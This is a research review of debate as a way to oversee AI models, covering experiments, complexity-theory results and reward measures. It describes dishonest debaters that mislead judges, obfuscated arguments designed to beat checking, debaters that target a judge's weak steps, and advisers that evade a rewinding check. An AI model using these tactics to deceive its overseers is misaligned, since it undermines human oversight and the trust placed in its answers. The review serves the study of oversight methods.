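H<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) − H<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*, *M*) > 0,

where H<sub>V</sub> is the uncertainty that remains for the best judge in V. Computation can create usable information in this sense, for example by decrypting a message that the observer has already intercepted. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect as making existing information easier to use, without adding any.

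Arguments can therefore inform a judge who has all the facts, which may be why critics helped some of the judges studied by Elasky and colleagues. Even a critic's "disagree" with no explanation can be useful, because it gives the judge the result of a computation the judge couldn't do. In the larger Qwen pairing, about 26% of solutions were wrong, and the critic rejected about 73% of those. If it had also rejected 5% of the correct solutions, a hypothetical figure, its disagreement would raise the chance that a solution was wrong from 26% to 84%.

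The judge can check the factorisation of 8,051 whoever wrote it, but relying on a bare verdict requires knowing how often the critic is right. A deceptive critic could say "disagree" just as easily about a correct solution.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) expected a judge that couldn't solve problems itself to gain more from extra debate turns, and their training results fit this. Validation accuracy with a weakened judge and an added rebuttal nearly matched accuracy with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But a judge must be able to follow the reasoning to benefit from it. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate MMLU exam questions in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge did no better than it did alone.

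Elasky and colleagues hope critics could also help with open-ended work, though they have not tested this. In such work, a flaw may be visible but hard to find, like an unstated causal assumption in a research proposal.

### Debaters who want to win and debaters who want to agree

The discussion so far has taken the transcript's information as given. Chen and colleagues ask what debaters would choose to write. In their model of competitive debate, each debater wants only to maximise the chance that the judge picks its side. They prove that in the worst case an ideal judge makes exactly as many errors as it would without the debate.

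The result depends on what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and impossible to check. A debater's chance of winning then depends on its words, not on which answer is correct. If it can use the same words whichever answer is correct, the most persuasive words are also the same. The debaters can therefore settle into an equilibrium (neither gains by changing its approach alone) in which the judge learns nothing about the answer from the transcript.

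This argument fails when the judge can verify what the debaters write. A debater can quote a line about the full oil tank only if the story contains one, so the truth limits what each side can write. The same holds for reasoning the judge can check, since nobody can produce a valid factorisation of a prime into smaller numbers. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that judges did worst when debaters could argue but not quote.

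In consensus-seeking debate, the debaters want to agree. Chen and colleagues model this as a filter that passes on only the points both accept. A filter can't add information, so the judge does no better than with the full exchange, and does worse if the filter removes an objection that would have changed the verdict.

They propose collaborative debate as an alternative, in which both debaters aim to give the judge new and truthful information. In their theory, its error rate is at most that of consensus-seeking debate, which is at most that of competitive debate. This ranking is weaker than it looks, for several reasons:

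- They score competitive debate at the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, and the other two at the best one.
- Their *X* already includes both debaters' initial answers and reasoning, so the theory measures only what further discussion adds. A judge who answers alone has much less.
- They define collaborative debaters as wanting to inform the judge. A supervisor who could count on that would have much less need of debate.
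- They claim that collaborative debate strictly reduces errors whenever the transcript carries information. The judge who moved from 90% to 95% or 80% is a counterexample.

Other models of competition give more hopeful results. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) finds that competition can force senders to reveal everything they know when a receiver chooses one of them to rely on. Its senders commit in advance to how their messages will depend on the truth, which debaters who can write whatever wins do not do. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) considers cases such as advisers who each recommend their own student for one job, and proves that the receiver can make truth-telling an equilibrium by randomizing its decisions in the right way.

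Chen and colleagues also tested the three kinds of debate on finding errors in GPT-4's responses. The table gives average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 combines the share of real errors found, which gets more weight, with the share of reported errors that were real. The first model in each pair was also the judge.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
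| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did far worse than the better model alone. The theorem can't explain this because an ideal judge never falls below its starting point. Real judges can be misled, as the researchers acknowledge, and the competitive transcripts contained more invented evidence and overconfident claims.

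The two setups also differed in more than the debaters' goals. Collaborative debaters had their quotations checked, looked for flaws in their own claims, and skipped the debate whenever their first answers agreed. Skipping those cases improved competitive debate too, but competitive debate still did worse than collaborative debate with every pair of models. The models were also following instructions to win or cooperate, not trained to do so, so the experiment tests prompts more than equilibria.

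### Two copies of the same model

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula in which debate is worth more the more the debaters' knowledge differs. Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in space, and the standard for a good answer as one further direction. A model's best score, *K*, is the length of the part of that direction that its knowledge covers. The second model may cover an additional part, of length η. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the debaters' combined score is √(*K*² + η²), and debate's advantage over the better model alone is

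Δ = √(*K*² + η²) − *K*.

With *K* = 0.8, debate's advantage is only 0.006 when η = 0.1, but 0.2 when η = 0.6. If both models know the same things, η is 0 and debate adds nothing. Young applies this to models trained on the same data, although he notes that randomness in training can still make them differ.

Competition can also eliminate debate's advantage when the best answer needs contributions from both models. Suppose the two models could score 1.0 by combining what they know, but only 0.7 if each plays it safe. In Young's analysis, they stop cooperating once the reward for arguing purely for their own side exceeds the difference, 0.3.

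Several experiments seem at first to contradict the claim that identical models gain nothing from debate. In the hidden-passage experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues (2024), both debaters were copies of one model, and most judges still gained. Carro and colleagues' human judges and three of Elasky and colleagues' judges also gained from debates between copies of one model, even though nothing was hidden.

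These results are consistent with the theorem, which makes a different comparison. Young compares debate with training one model against the same standard, and assumes a judge who already scores every answer perfectly. The experiments compare an imperfect judge's accuracy with and without help. That judge can become more accurate whenever the debaters know or can work out more than the judge, even if both debaters know exactly the same things.

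The experiments offer some support for Young's claim when we compare debate with a single copy of the debater. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it read the story itself, but 76% when it judged a debate between two copies that had read it. In the three pairings where a critic helped, judges were about as accurate as the critic alone. When Khan and colleagues used one model as both debaters and judge with nothing hidden, debate did worse than the best single-model method on all ten benchmarks except TruthfulQA.

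A supervisor who could trust one copy would therefore usually do as well without a debate, but oversight is for cases where the supervisor can't trust it. A second copy with the opposite goal adds no knowledge, so η is still 0, but the judge learns about the full oil tank, which a single copy defending the wrong answer would have left out. Young's model leaves out this benefit because its judge is perfect and can't be deceived.

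Differences in knowledge are also not enough by themselves. Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfect way of combining two different models would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors, but competitive debate between such models still made the results worse. Jiang and colleagues also used debaters from different companies, yet their weak judges did no better than chance. None of these experiments tested Young's prediction directly, which would require keeping the judge and the questions fixed and comparing debates between two copies of one model with debates between equally capable models trained on different data.

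## What complexity theory predicts, and how the predictions fare

A transcript can help a judge who already has all the facts, because it can contain reasoning the judge couldn't have done alone. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, describes how far such help could go. It also supplied the original argument for debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used three classes of problem to compare what a judge can decide alone, with one written proof, and with a debate.

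P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Deciding whether a number is prime is in P. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, finding a seating plan for 200 wedding guests, some of whom refuse to share a table, may take very long, but anyone can check a finished plan quickly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. PSPACE includes all of NP, which includes all of P. Researchers generally believe that NP contains harder problems than P does, and that PSPACE contains harder problems than NP does.

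Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time program, H, and the debaters, Alice and Bob, as having unlimited computing power.

| What the judge has | When the answer to question *q* is "yes" | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(*q*) accepts | P |
| One written proof | For some proof *x*, H(*q*, *x*) accepts | NP |
| One statement from each debater | For some *x* and every reply *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts | A class called Σ<sub>2</sub>P, which includes NP |
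| A debate whose length grows polynomially with the question | The same pattern, with many more turns | PSPACE |

The first row corresponds to direct questioning, and the second to a consultancy in which the judge can't ask questions. In the third row, Alice can force a win only if she has a statement that wins against every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every" to the condition for winning.

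Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. For real debates, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

### From a long count to a single number

One of their examples shows how a judge can settle a question without following the whole argument. Alice and Bob disagree about how many prime numbers there are in a range too large for the judge to count. In a small version, the range is 0 to 15, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and Alice falsely claims seven. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob says which half she got wrong. They repeat this with that half until one number is left.

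| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes | True count in that half |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 | 2 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 | 1 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 | 0 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 | 0 |

The judge checks that Alice's halves add up each time and then checks whether 15 is prime. Since 15 = 3 × 5, Alice loses. A false total forces her to give a false count for at least one half, however she splits the range. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

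Sixteen numbers take four rounds, and about a million take 20. The same method works for any long chain of reasoning. Alice states what she has established by the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

### When one adviser is enough

A judge can also decide the problems in PSPACE by questioning a single adviser with unlimited computing power instead of listening to two debaters. Adi Shamir proved this in a theorem called IP = PSPACE, published in 1992. The adviser may be dishonest, but it can almost never convince the judge of a false answer.

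The method rewrites the problem as claims about polynomials, which the judge tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than 10 points. If the judge picks one of a million points at random, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the test.

The comparison between NP and PSPACE predicts that debate beats consultancy, but it assumes a consultant who hands over a proof and answers no questions. Once the judge can ask questions, complexity theory gives debate no advantage over consultancy on problems with an exact mathematical definition.

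In theory, debate has an advantage over questioning a single adviser when correctness depends on human judgment. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair, but nobody can write down the formula that person uses. Theorists model such a judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. Shamir's method would need the oracle's formula at points that don't correspond to any real question, where the oracle has no meaningful answers. Debate only requires an ordinary question to the oracle at the end, so its theorem holds with any oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false once the computation may consult a black box, and that making two advisers compete makes efficient checking possible again.

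Theory therefore predicts that debate will beat interactive consultancy when the answer depends on human judgment or another black box, such as a large database, but not when the task is mathematics, logic or code with a precise definition of correctness. In the nine-task study, however, debate also beat assigned consultancy on mathematics and logic puzzles. This doesn't contradict Shamir's theorem, because the judges asked ordinary questions and didn't know his method, but it does mean that the theorems don't explain debate's lead on those tasks. A more likely reason is that a consultant can leave out inconvenient points.

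Even when human judgment matters, one adviser is sometimes enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) covers tasks whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers behind it are wrong. The adviser lists the answers it relied on and proves that the result follows from them, and the judge spot-checks the list. If a false result requires more than 5% of the listed answers to be false, 60 random checks will catch at least one false answer about 95% of the time. The paper also covers oracles (sources of answers) with a simple algebraic structure. No such method works for every task, because the judge would have to check every answer when the result depends on all of them being right.

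*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reduces the work of oversight by restoring the adviser to a saved state before each question, so that it can't adapt one reply to another. In a test with a simple image classifier as the oracle, the checking program made a median of about 76 queries, while the largest full computation needed 67 million. The guarantee fails if the adviser can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

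### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which of Alice's counts is wrong, and unlimited computing power lets him do this. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake in a long argument for it.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that dishonest debaters could exploit this when people debated physics questions. They call the problem obfuscated arguments and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to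 find the factors, which the example assumes is infeasible.

Repeatedly halving the argument no longer helps, because the honest debater has to guess which half contains the false step at every split. If one step in a 1,024-step argument is false, ten guesses lead to it in only one of every 1,024 debates on average.

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to build such an argument on other subjects. The debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believe this is possible for every physics question they studied.

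The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be long too. Two honest arguments in these experiments had reached about 30 steps each before they were half written out. Nearly every step in an obfuscated argument survives checking, as every step in an honest one does.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the computing power to verify. If debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which resembles NP except that the judge may use random checks. They are less sure how much obfuscation matters in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can also be vague or change the subject. The language models in the experiments described so far argued in free form, so their results provide little evidence about how serious a problem obfuscation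 is.

### Narrower guarantees for limited debaters

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step. Bob reads the whole argument and names one step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

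One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice lists her decisions about which studies to include, with the evidence for each. She might exclude one study as flawed and estimate that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob disputes this, raters assess that study, and Alice wins if their answers come close enough to her estimate. The guarantee requires more work if small changes in people's judgments can greatly change the final result.

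Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of the transcript the judge has to read. If Alice writes out a computation with *s* elementary steps, log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits are enough. For about a million steps, this is 23 bits. Twenty identify the step Bob disputes, and the other three give Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. Their broader result covers every problem that debate can decide efficiently, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

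Writing everything out is often impractical. A programmer would have to document why every part of a large program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead lets Alice split her claim into smaller ones as the debate goes on, but changes who has to find a mistake. Bob gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is too high or too low, and they debate that claim next.

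If Alice's argument contains a flaw that neither she nor Bob can find, Bob can assign low probabilities to many of her claims, and she can't reliably show that any particular probability is unreasonable. In the factoring example, Bob could say that each of the two statements about factors may well be false, so he no longer has to know which one is.

Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument that needs all of its smaller claims to be true. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. An unstable argument loses on average whether or not it is correct. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later corrected the error.

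*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that stability may be rare because most real computations contain at least one unstable point. For example, if a debater misinterprets the task at the start, any amount of good evidence afterwards may support the wrong answer.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an argument depends on its parts. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice lists 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers are unsound or don't support it. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of these by picking a paper from her list at random. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single bad one could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as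 1 in 50.

The measure, fractional block sensitivity (ρ), is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If ρ is too high, Bob can point this out and Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks one smaller claim at random, using calculated probabilities, and Alice must defend it in the same way. After *d* levels, a person judges the last claim. Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, which is 1 in 64 for ρ = 4 and three levels. About 190 such debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything could require judging 99³ claims, or about 970,000.

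Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. Improving substantially would require knowing something about how people judge, such as which questions they tend to get wrong.

These results bring debate closer to the single-adviser methods. A stable argument is one in which random checks have a reasonable chance of catching a lie, and a judge can use them against a single adviser too. Li and colleagues show that the condition used by Chen, Kalai and Xi is a special case of their own condition, with a single level of splitting. Debate has the advantage that Alice can divide up her claims as she goes, whereas the single-adviser method needs the whole computation specified in advance.

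Debate has a clearer advantage when Alice can write out the entire argument and one false step would ruin it. The advantage depends on an honest opponent, who can read every step and point the judge to the false one. A judge with only one untrusted adviser might have to check every step.

### Long arguments that can survive a mistake

If the theory describes real debates, debate should help most on questions that need a long argument, provided a few mistakes in the argument don't change its conclusion. The experiments barely test this prediction.

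On tasks where the judge cannot see the passage, a line or two of it often decides the question. Quoting those lines is like giving a short proof in NP, and checking whether the other side has a better quotation adds only one more step. Success on such short arguments is weak evidence that debate can handle long ones.

In the first test of debate, by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, claimed different labels, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge who couldn't see the image. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the pixels, the honest one beat every possible lie on 88.9% of images. The researchers described the test as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", because the programs' advantage over the judge was seeing the image. The test therefore measured how well debate makes up for missing information,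 not how well it handles difficult reasoning.

Closed questions about facts don't divide obviously into smaller claims. Mathematics problems and logic puzzles do, but they aren't stable, because a single wrong step usually ruins the answer. They are short enough to write out in full, so they suit doubly-efficient debate, but the experiments didn't use its rules. Elasky and colleagues found that critics sometimes helped on logic and code, but didn't measure how the gain changed with the length of the argument.

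Barnes and Christiano's physics debates come closest to testing long arguments, and the honest side did badly in them. This is evidence against the earlier rules for splitting arguments, but not against the newer rules, which were designed to deal with obfuscation.

The example with 99 papers suggests a better experiment. Researchers could invent a collection of short studies, some with obvious flaws, and ask whether most of the sound ones support a claim. They could then vary the size of the majority and the number of levels of evidence each study depends on. Under the rules proposed by Li and colleagues, debate should work well with a large majority and require much more work as the majority shrinks or the number of levels grows. If judges did as badly with a large majority as with a small one, the cause would be the debaters or the judge, not the structure of the argument.

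### What a reply should add

The original theory also predicts that more rounds help, because each one lets the judge decide harder problems. But in the later theory, if Alice has written out the full argument, one reply from Bob is enough, provided that he names the faulty step. More rounds should matter only when the argument is too long to write out.

Researchers found little benefit from extra rounds. This is compatible with the theory for stories, which need only short arguments, but harder to reconcile with it for closed questions. Replies did help in training when Kenton and colleagues (2026) weakened the judge, which fits the idea that replies matter most when the judge can't solve the problem.

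The gains that Elasky and colleagues found support the use of accurate critics more than they support the theorems about debate. Each critic read a finished solution before responding, as in the later theory, but most of the benefit came from a bare "agree" or "disagree". In doubly-efficient debate, Bob must instead point to something the judge can check.

### A judge who is right about single steps

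All the debate theorems assume that the judge can settle the last, smallest disagreement correctly, either always or at least often enough that repeated judgments reveal the answer. A judge with high average accuracy can still fail, because a debater may choose which step the judge sees.

Suppose a correct argument has 100 steps, and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The chance of wrongly rejecting at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. A dishonest opponent who knew the judge's weaknesses could find such a step and dispute it. Showing the step to several judges would help if their mistakes were random, but not if they all made the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) allow for random disagreement between raters but leave open what happens when human judgment is wrong on some questions.

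The experiments give good reason to worry about this assumption. On the logic puzzles, the strongest judge often chose the wrong answer after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge in their physics debates often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which each person judged only one step of an argument. Their judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

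In the model used by Zhang and colleagues, a person questions one adviser and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. A person who carries out each check correctly 95% of the time would get through 20 checks of a true claim without a mistake only 36% of the time. Using smaller checks helps only if each one is easy enough to offset the larger number of checks.

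Of the three predictions, the evidence best supports the one that debate depends on a judge who can assess single steps, though this doesn't make debate look more useful. The theorems don't predict that debate will help when judges can't assess the steps, so the poor results on logic puzzles show that the theorems didn't apply to the judge in those experiments.

### Prompted debaters and optimal play

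Defenders of debate can reply that the theorems describe debaters who play as well as possible, while most experiments just tell a model to argue for an answer. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on this research, describes the goal as a guarantee that holds "at equilibrium once you've converged", meaning after training has settled. A model never trained for debate may repeat itself, miss the flaw in its opponent's argument, or defend a wrong answer badly.

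This is a fair objection to treating the failures as a refutation. It applies equally to the successes, since a dishonest debater trained to win might have misled judges more often. The digit experiment came closer to optimal play because the programs tried 10,000 continuations before each move, but the game had only a few moves and no language.

The reply is less convincing when debate fails because of the judge. A debater that has already found the flaw, as on the logic puzzles, doesn't need to reason better. Training might teach that debater to explain the flaw in a way the judge could follow, but would also teach its opponent to exploit the judge's mistakes. Irving and colleagues recognised that people might believe false arguments even under optimal play, and that only experiments could show how often.

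They also worried that training might never settle. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start winning by lying again. The researchers also had no proof that debaters close to optimal play would be nearly honest, which matters because real training never reaches the optimum exactly.

A more basic difficulty, raised in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, is that the honest side may have a winning strategy that the debaters can't discover. In the paper's model, the debaters don't know the judge's rule for deciding who wins and must learn it from verdicts. The paper gives an example in which opposing debaters can't learn the correct answers, but cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes. Competition gives an honest debater a reason to expose a lie, but in this example it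 also stops the debaters from using the judge's feedback efficiently.

Wrong verdicts make learning harder still. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a good method's error rate can approach the share of labels that are wrong. But for some debate problems, each wrong verdict can lead to many wrong answers, even with the best deterministic learning method. So a judge accurate enough to make debate look useful in a test with fixed models could still be too unreliable for training.

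## Measures of what a protocol rewards

Judge accuracy measures how many verdicts are right. In training, the model is rewarded when the judge accepts its answer, and answers that earn more reward become more common. A protocol therefore has to reward a correct answer more than a wrong one, whichever the model currently tends to give.

High judge accuracy doesn't guarantee that a protocol rewards right answers more than wrong ones. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. The judge is as accurate as the model, but the model earns the same reward whether its answer is right or wrong, so training on these verdicts would teach it nothing about which answers are correct.

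### Accuracy and the reward gap

Suppose the model gives the correct answer on a share *c* of questions. The judge accepts a share *t* of its correct answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones. Then

judge accuracy = *ct* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*),

reward gap = *t* − *f*.

The reward gap depends only on how the judge treats right and wrong answers, whereas accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. Under OpenTrust, *t* and *f* are both 1, so accuracy equals *c* and the gap is 0.

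When a coin toss assigns the answer, *c* is 0.5 and accuracy becomes 0.5 + (*t* − *f*)/2, so the accuracy of assigned consultancy is the reward gap on another scale. The same holds for debates with assigned sides, because the judge accepts exactly one of the two answers. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 54% with assigned consultancy and 76% with debate, which correspond to reward gaps of 8 and 52 percentage points. The even split makes assigned consultancy unrealistic, but it also makes its accuracy a reasonable guide to what it would reward. Once the model chooses its own side, accuracy no longer depends only on the reward gap.

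### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues (2024) asked whether a protocol would amplify a model's existing mistakes, that is, whether a strong model that believes a wrong answer can persuade a weaker judge of it. As with open debate, they reused existing transcripts, keeping the consultancies in which the model had to defend its own answer. That answer was correct on 88% of hidden-passage questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

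Judges' overall accuracy was at least as high with open consultancy as with open debate in most comparisons. On hidden-passage tasks, judges were more accurate with consultancy. On closed questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both protocols, and the weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy. On image questions, which were tested with only one judge, accuracy was about equal under the two protocols.

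The results changed when the researchers separated the model's right choices from its wrong ones. Judges did slightly better with consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, but much worse when it had chosen wrongly. In the researchers' summary, the consultant convinced judges equally well whether or not it was right. Taken literally, this means a reward gap of zero, as under OpenTrust.

A correction to the results supports the same conclusion. After Roger questioned the scores for open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues found a bug: they had selected transcripts by the weak judge's own answer instead of the consultant's. They revised their charts in July 2024. The fix raised the weak judges' accuracy to roughly the consultant's own, which is also what a judge would score by accepting every answer the consultant gave.

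But these splits compare different questions. The researchers found that judges caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy, and suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Judges also did worse in open debate when the model's own choice was wrong. They were not told which debater had chosen freely, so question difficulty probably explains this result too. For training, the relevant comparison is between a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, which assigned consultancy provides by running each question once with each answer.

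### How the ranking can flip with the same judge

The following invented figures show how open consultancy can win on accuracy while debate gives the better reward. In consultancy, the judge is right 90% of the time when the model is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. In debate, the figures are 80% and 55%. The two protocols have equal accuracy when

0.9*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*) = 0.8*c* + 0.55(1 − *c*),

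which gives *c* = 0.25/0.35, or about 71%. Consultancy gains 10 points on questions the model gets right and loses 25 on those it gets wrong, so it comes out ahead once the model has more than 2.5 right answers for every wrong one.

| Questions the model gets right | Accuracy with open consultancy | Accuracy with open debate | Accuracy if the judge accepts everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60.0% | 67.5% | 50% |
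| 71% | 72.6% | 72.8% | 71% |
| 84% | 80.4% | 76.0% | 84% |
| 88% | 82.8% | 77.0% | 88% |

The last three rows use the shares Kenton and colleagues found for their three types of task. The judge's behaviour under each protocol is the same in every row, but debate wins with a 50/50 assignment and loses by almost 6 points when the model is right 88% of the time. Differences in ranking between tasks can therefore come from how good the model is at each task. When the model is right more than 75% of the time, accepting every answer is more accurate than either protocol, so a supervisor who cared only about accuracy would not use the judge.

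The reward gap is larger in debate than in consultancy in every row. A correct answer wins 90% of the time in consultancy and a wrong one 70%, a gap of 20 points. In debate the figures are 80% and 45%, a gap of 35 points.

Researchers who let the model produce its own answers have used measures that are less sensitive to *c* than accuracy is. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between verdicts and the truth. It accounts for all four combinations of right and wrong answers and verdicts. The next table applies each measure to the invented judge when the model is right 88% of the time.

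| Measure | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 82.8% | 77.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Reward gap | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Only accuracy favours consultancy here. Macro-F1 barely separates the two, so a study could report a near-tie between protocols with quite different incentives.

### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure the incentive directly. For each question, they run the protocol once with a model arguing for the true answer and once with a model arguing for the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is

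ASD = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>,

where *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This judge usually falls for the lie, but telling the truth still pays better.

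If we treat the acceptance rates in the invented example as probabilities, consultancy has an ASD of log(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 and debate has one of log(0.8/0.45) = 0.58. The logarithm can exaggerate small differences. A judge who gave true answers a probability of 0.10 and false ones 0.02 would have an ASD of 1.61, far above debate's, although the two probabilities differ by only 8 percentage points.

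In their experiments, the researchers replaced the logarithm with a squared-error score to avoid infinite values. Their formula simplifies to twice the reward gap:

−[(*p*<sub>true</sub> − 1)² + *p*<sub>false</sub>²] + [*p*<sub>true</sub>² + (*p*<sub>false</sub> − 1)²] = 2(*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>).

They argue that earlier experiments were wrong to compare debate with consultancy by judge accuracy. With the squared-error ASD, this criticism is much weaker for assigned consultancy, because under a 50/50 assignment the average probability on the correct answer ranks the two protocols exactly as the ASD does. The criticism still applies to open consultancy.

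When the judge lacks information, researchers can also use the ASD to evaluate direct questioning as a rival training method, as well as a test of what the judge knows. The judge answers alone, and the model earns more when the judge has put more probability on the model's answer. If the judge can't see the passage and gives each option 50%, the model earns the same whichever answer it gives, so the ASD is 0. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare this setup to supervised learning, in which a developer trains the model on the judge's own answers.

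The squared-error ASD doesn't correct for the information that debaters pass on, because for both direct questioning and simultaneous debate between identical models it depends only on the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer. Debate would keep its lead on hidden-passage tasks, and judges who did worse with debate than alone on closed questions would still give a weaker reward with it. The reversals between debate and direct questioning are therefore not a side effect of measuring accuracy.

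### A ranking from 100 mathematics problems

The researchers tried the measure on 100 GSM8K problems, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote plausible wrong solutions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had no calculator. The debaters and consultants were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

They tested four versions each of debate and consultancy. Each version had two or four turns. In consultancy, either the judge or the consultant spoke first, and in debate, the two sides wrote either at the same time or one after the other. They also tested a protocol called Propaganda, which imitates ordinary training on human feedback. In it, the judge reads a single argument for one answer and can't ask questions. The reward gaps below are half the reported ASD.

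| Protocol | ASD (maximum 2) | Reward gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Direct questioning | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Assigned consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate came first, but its lead over direct questioning was modest. The judge gave the correct answer an average probability of 84% to 86% after a debate and 81% when answering alone. With only 100 questions, this is weak evidence that debate helps on closed questions.

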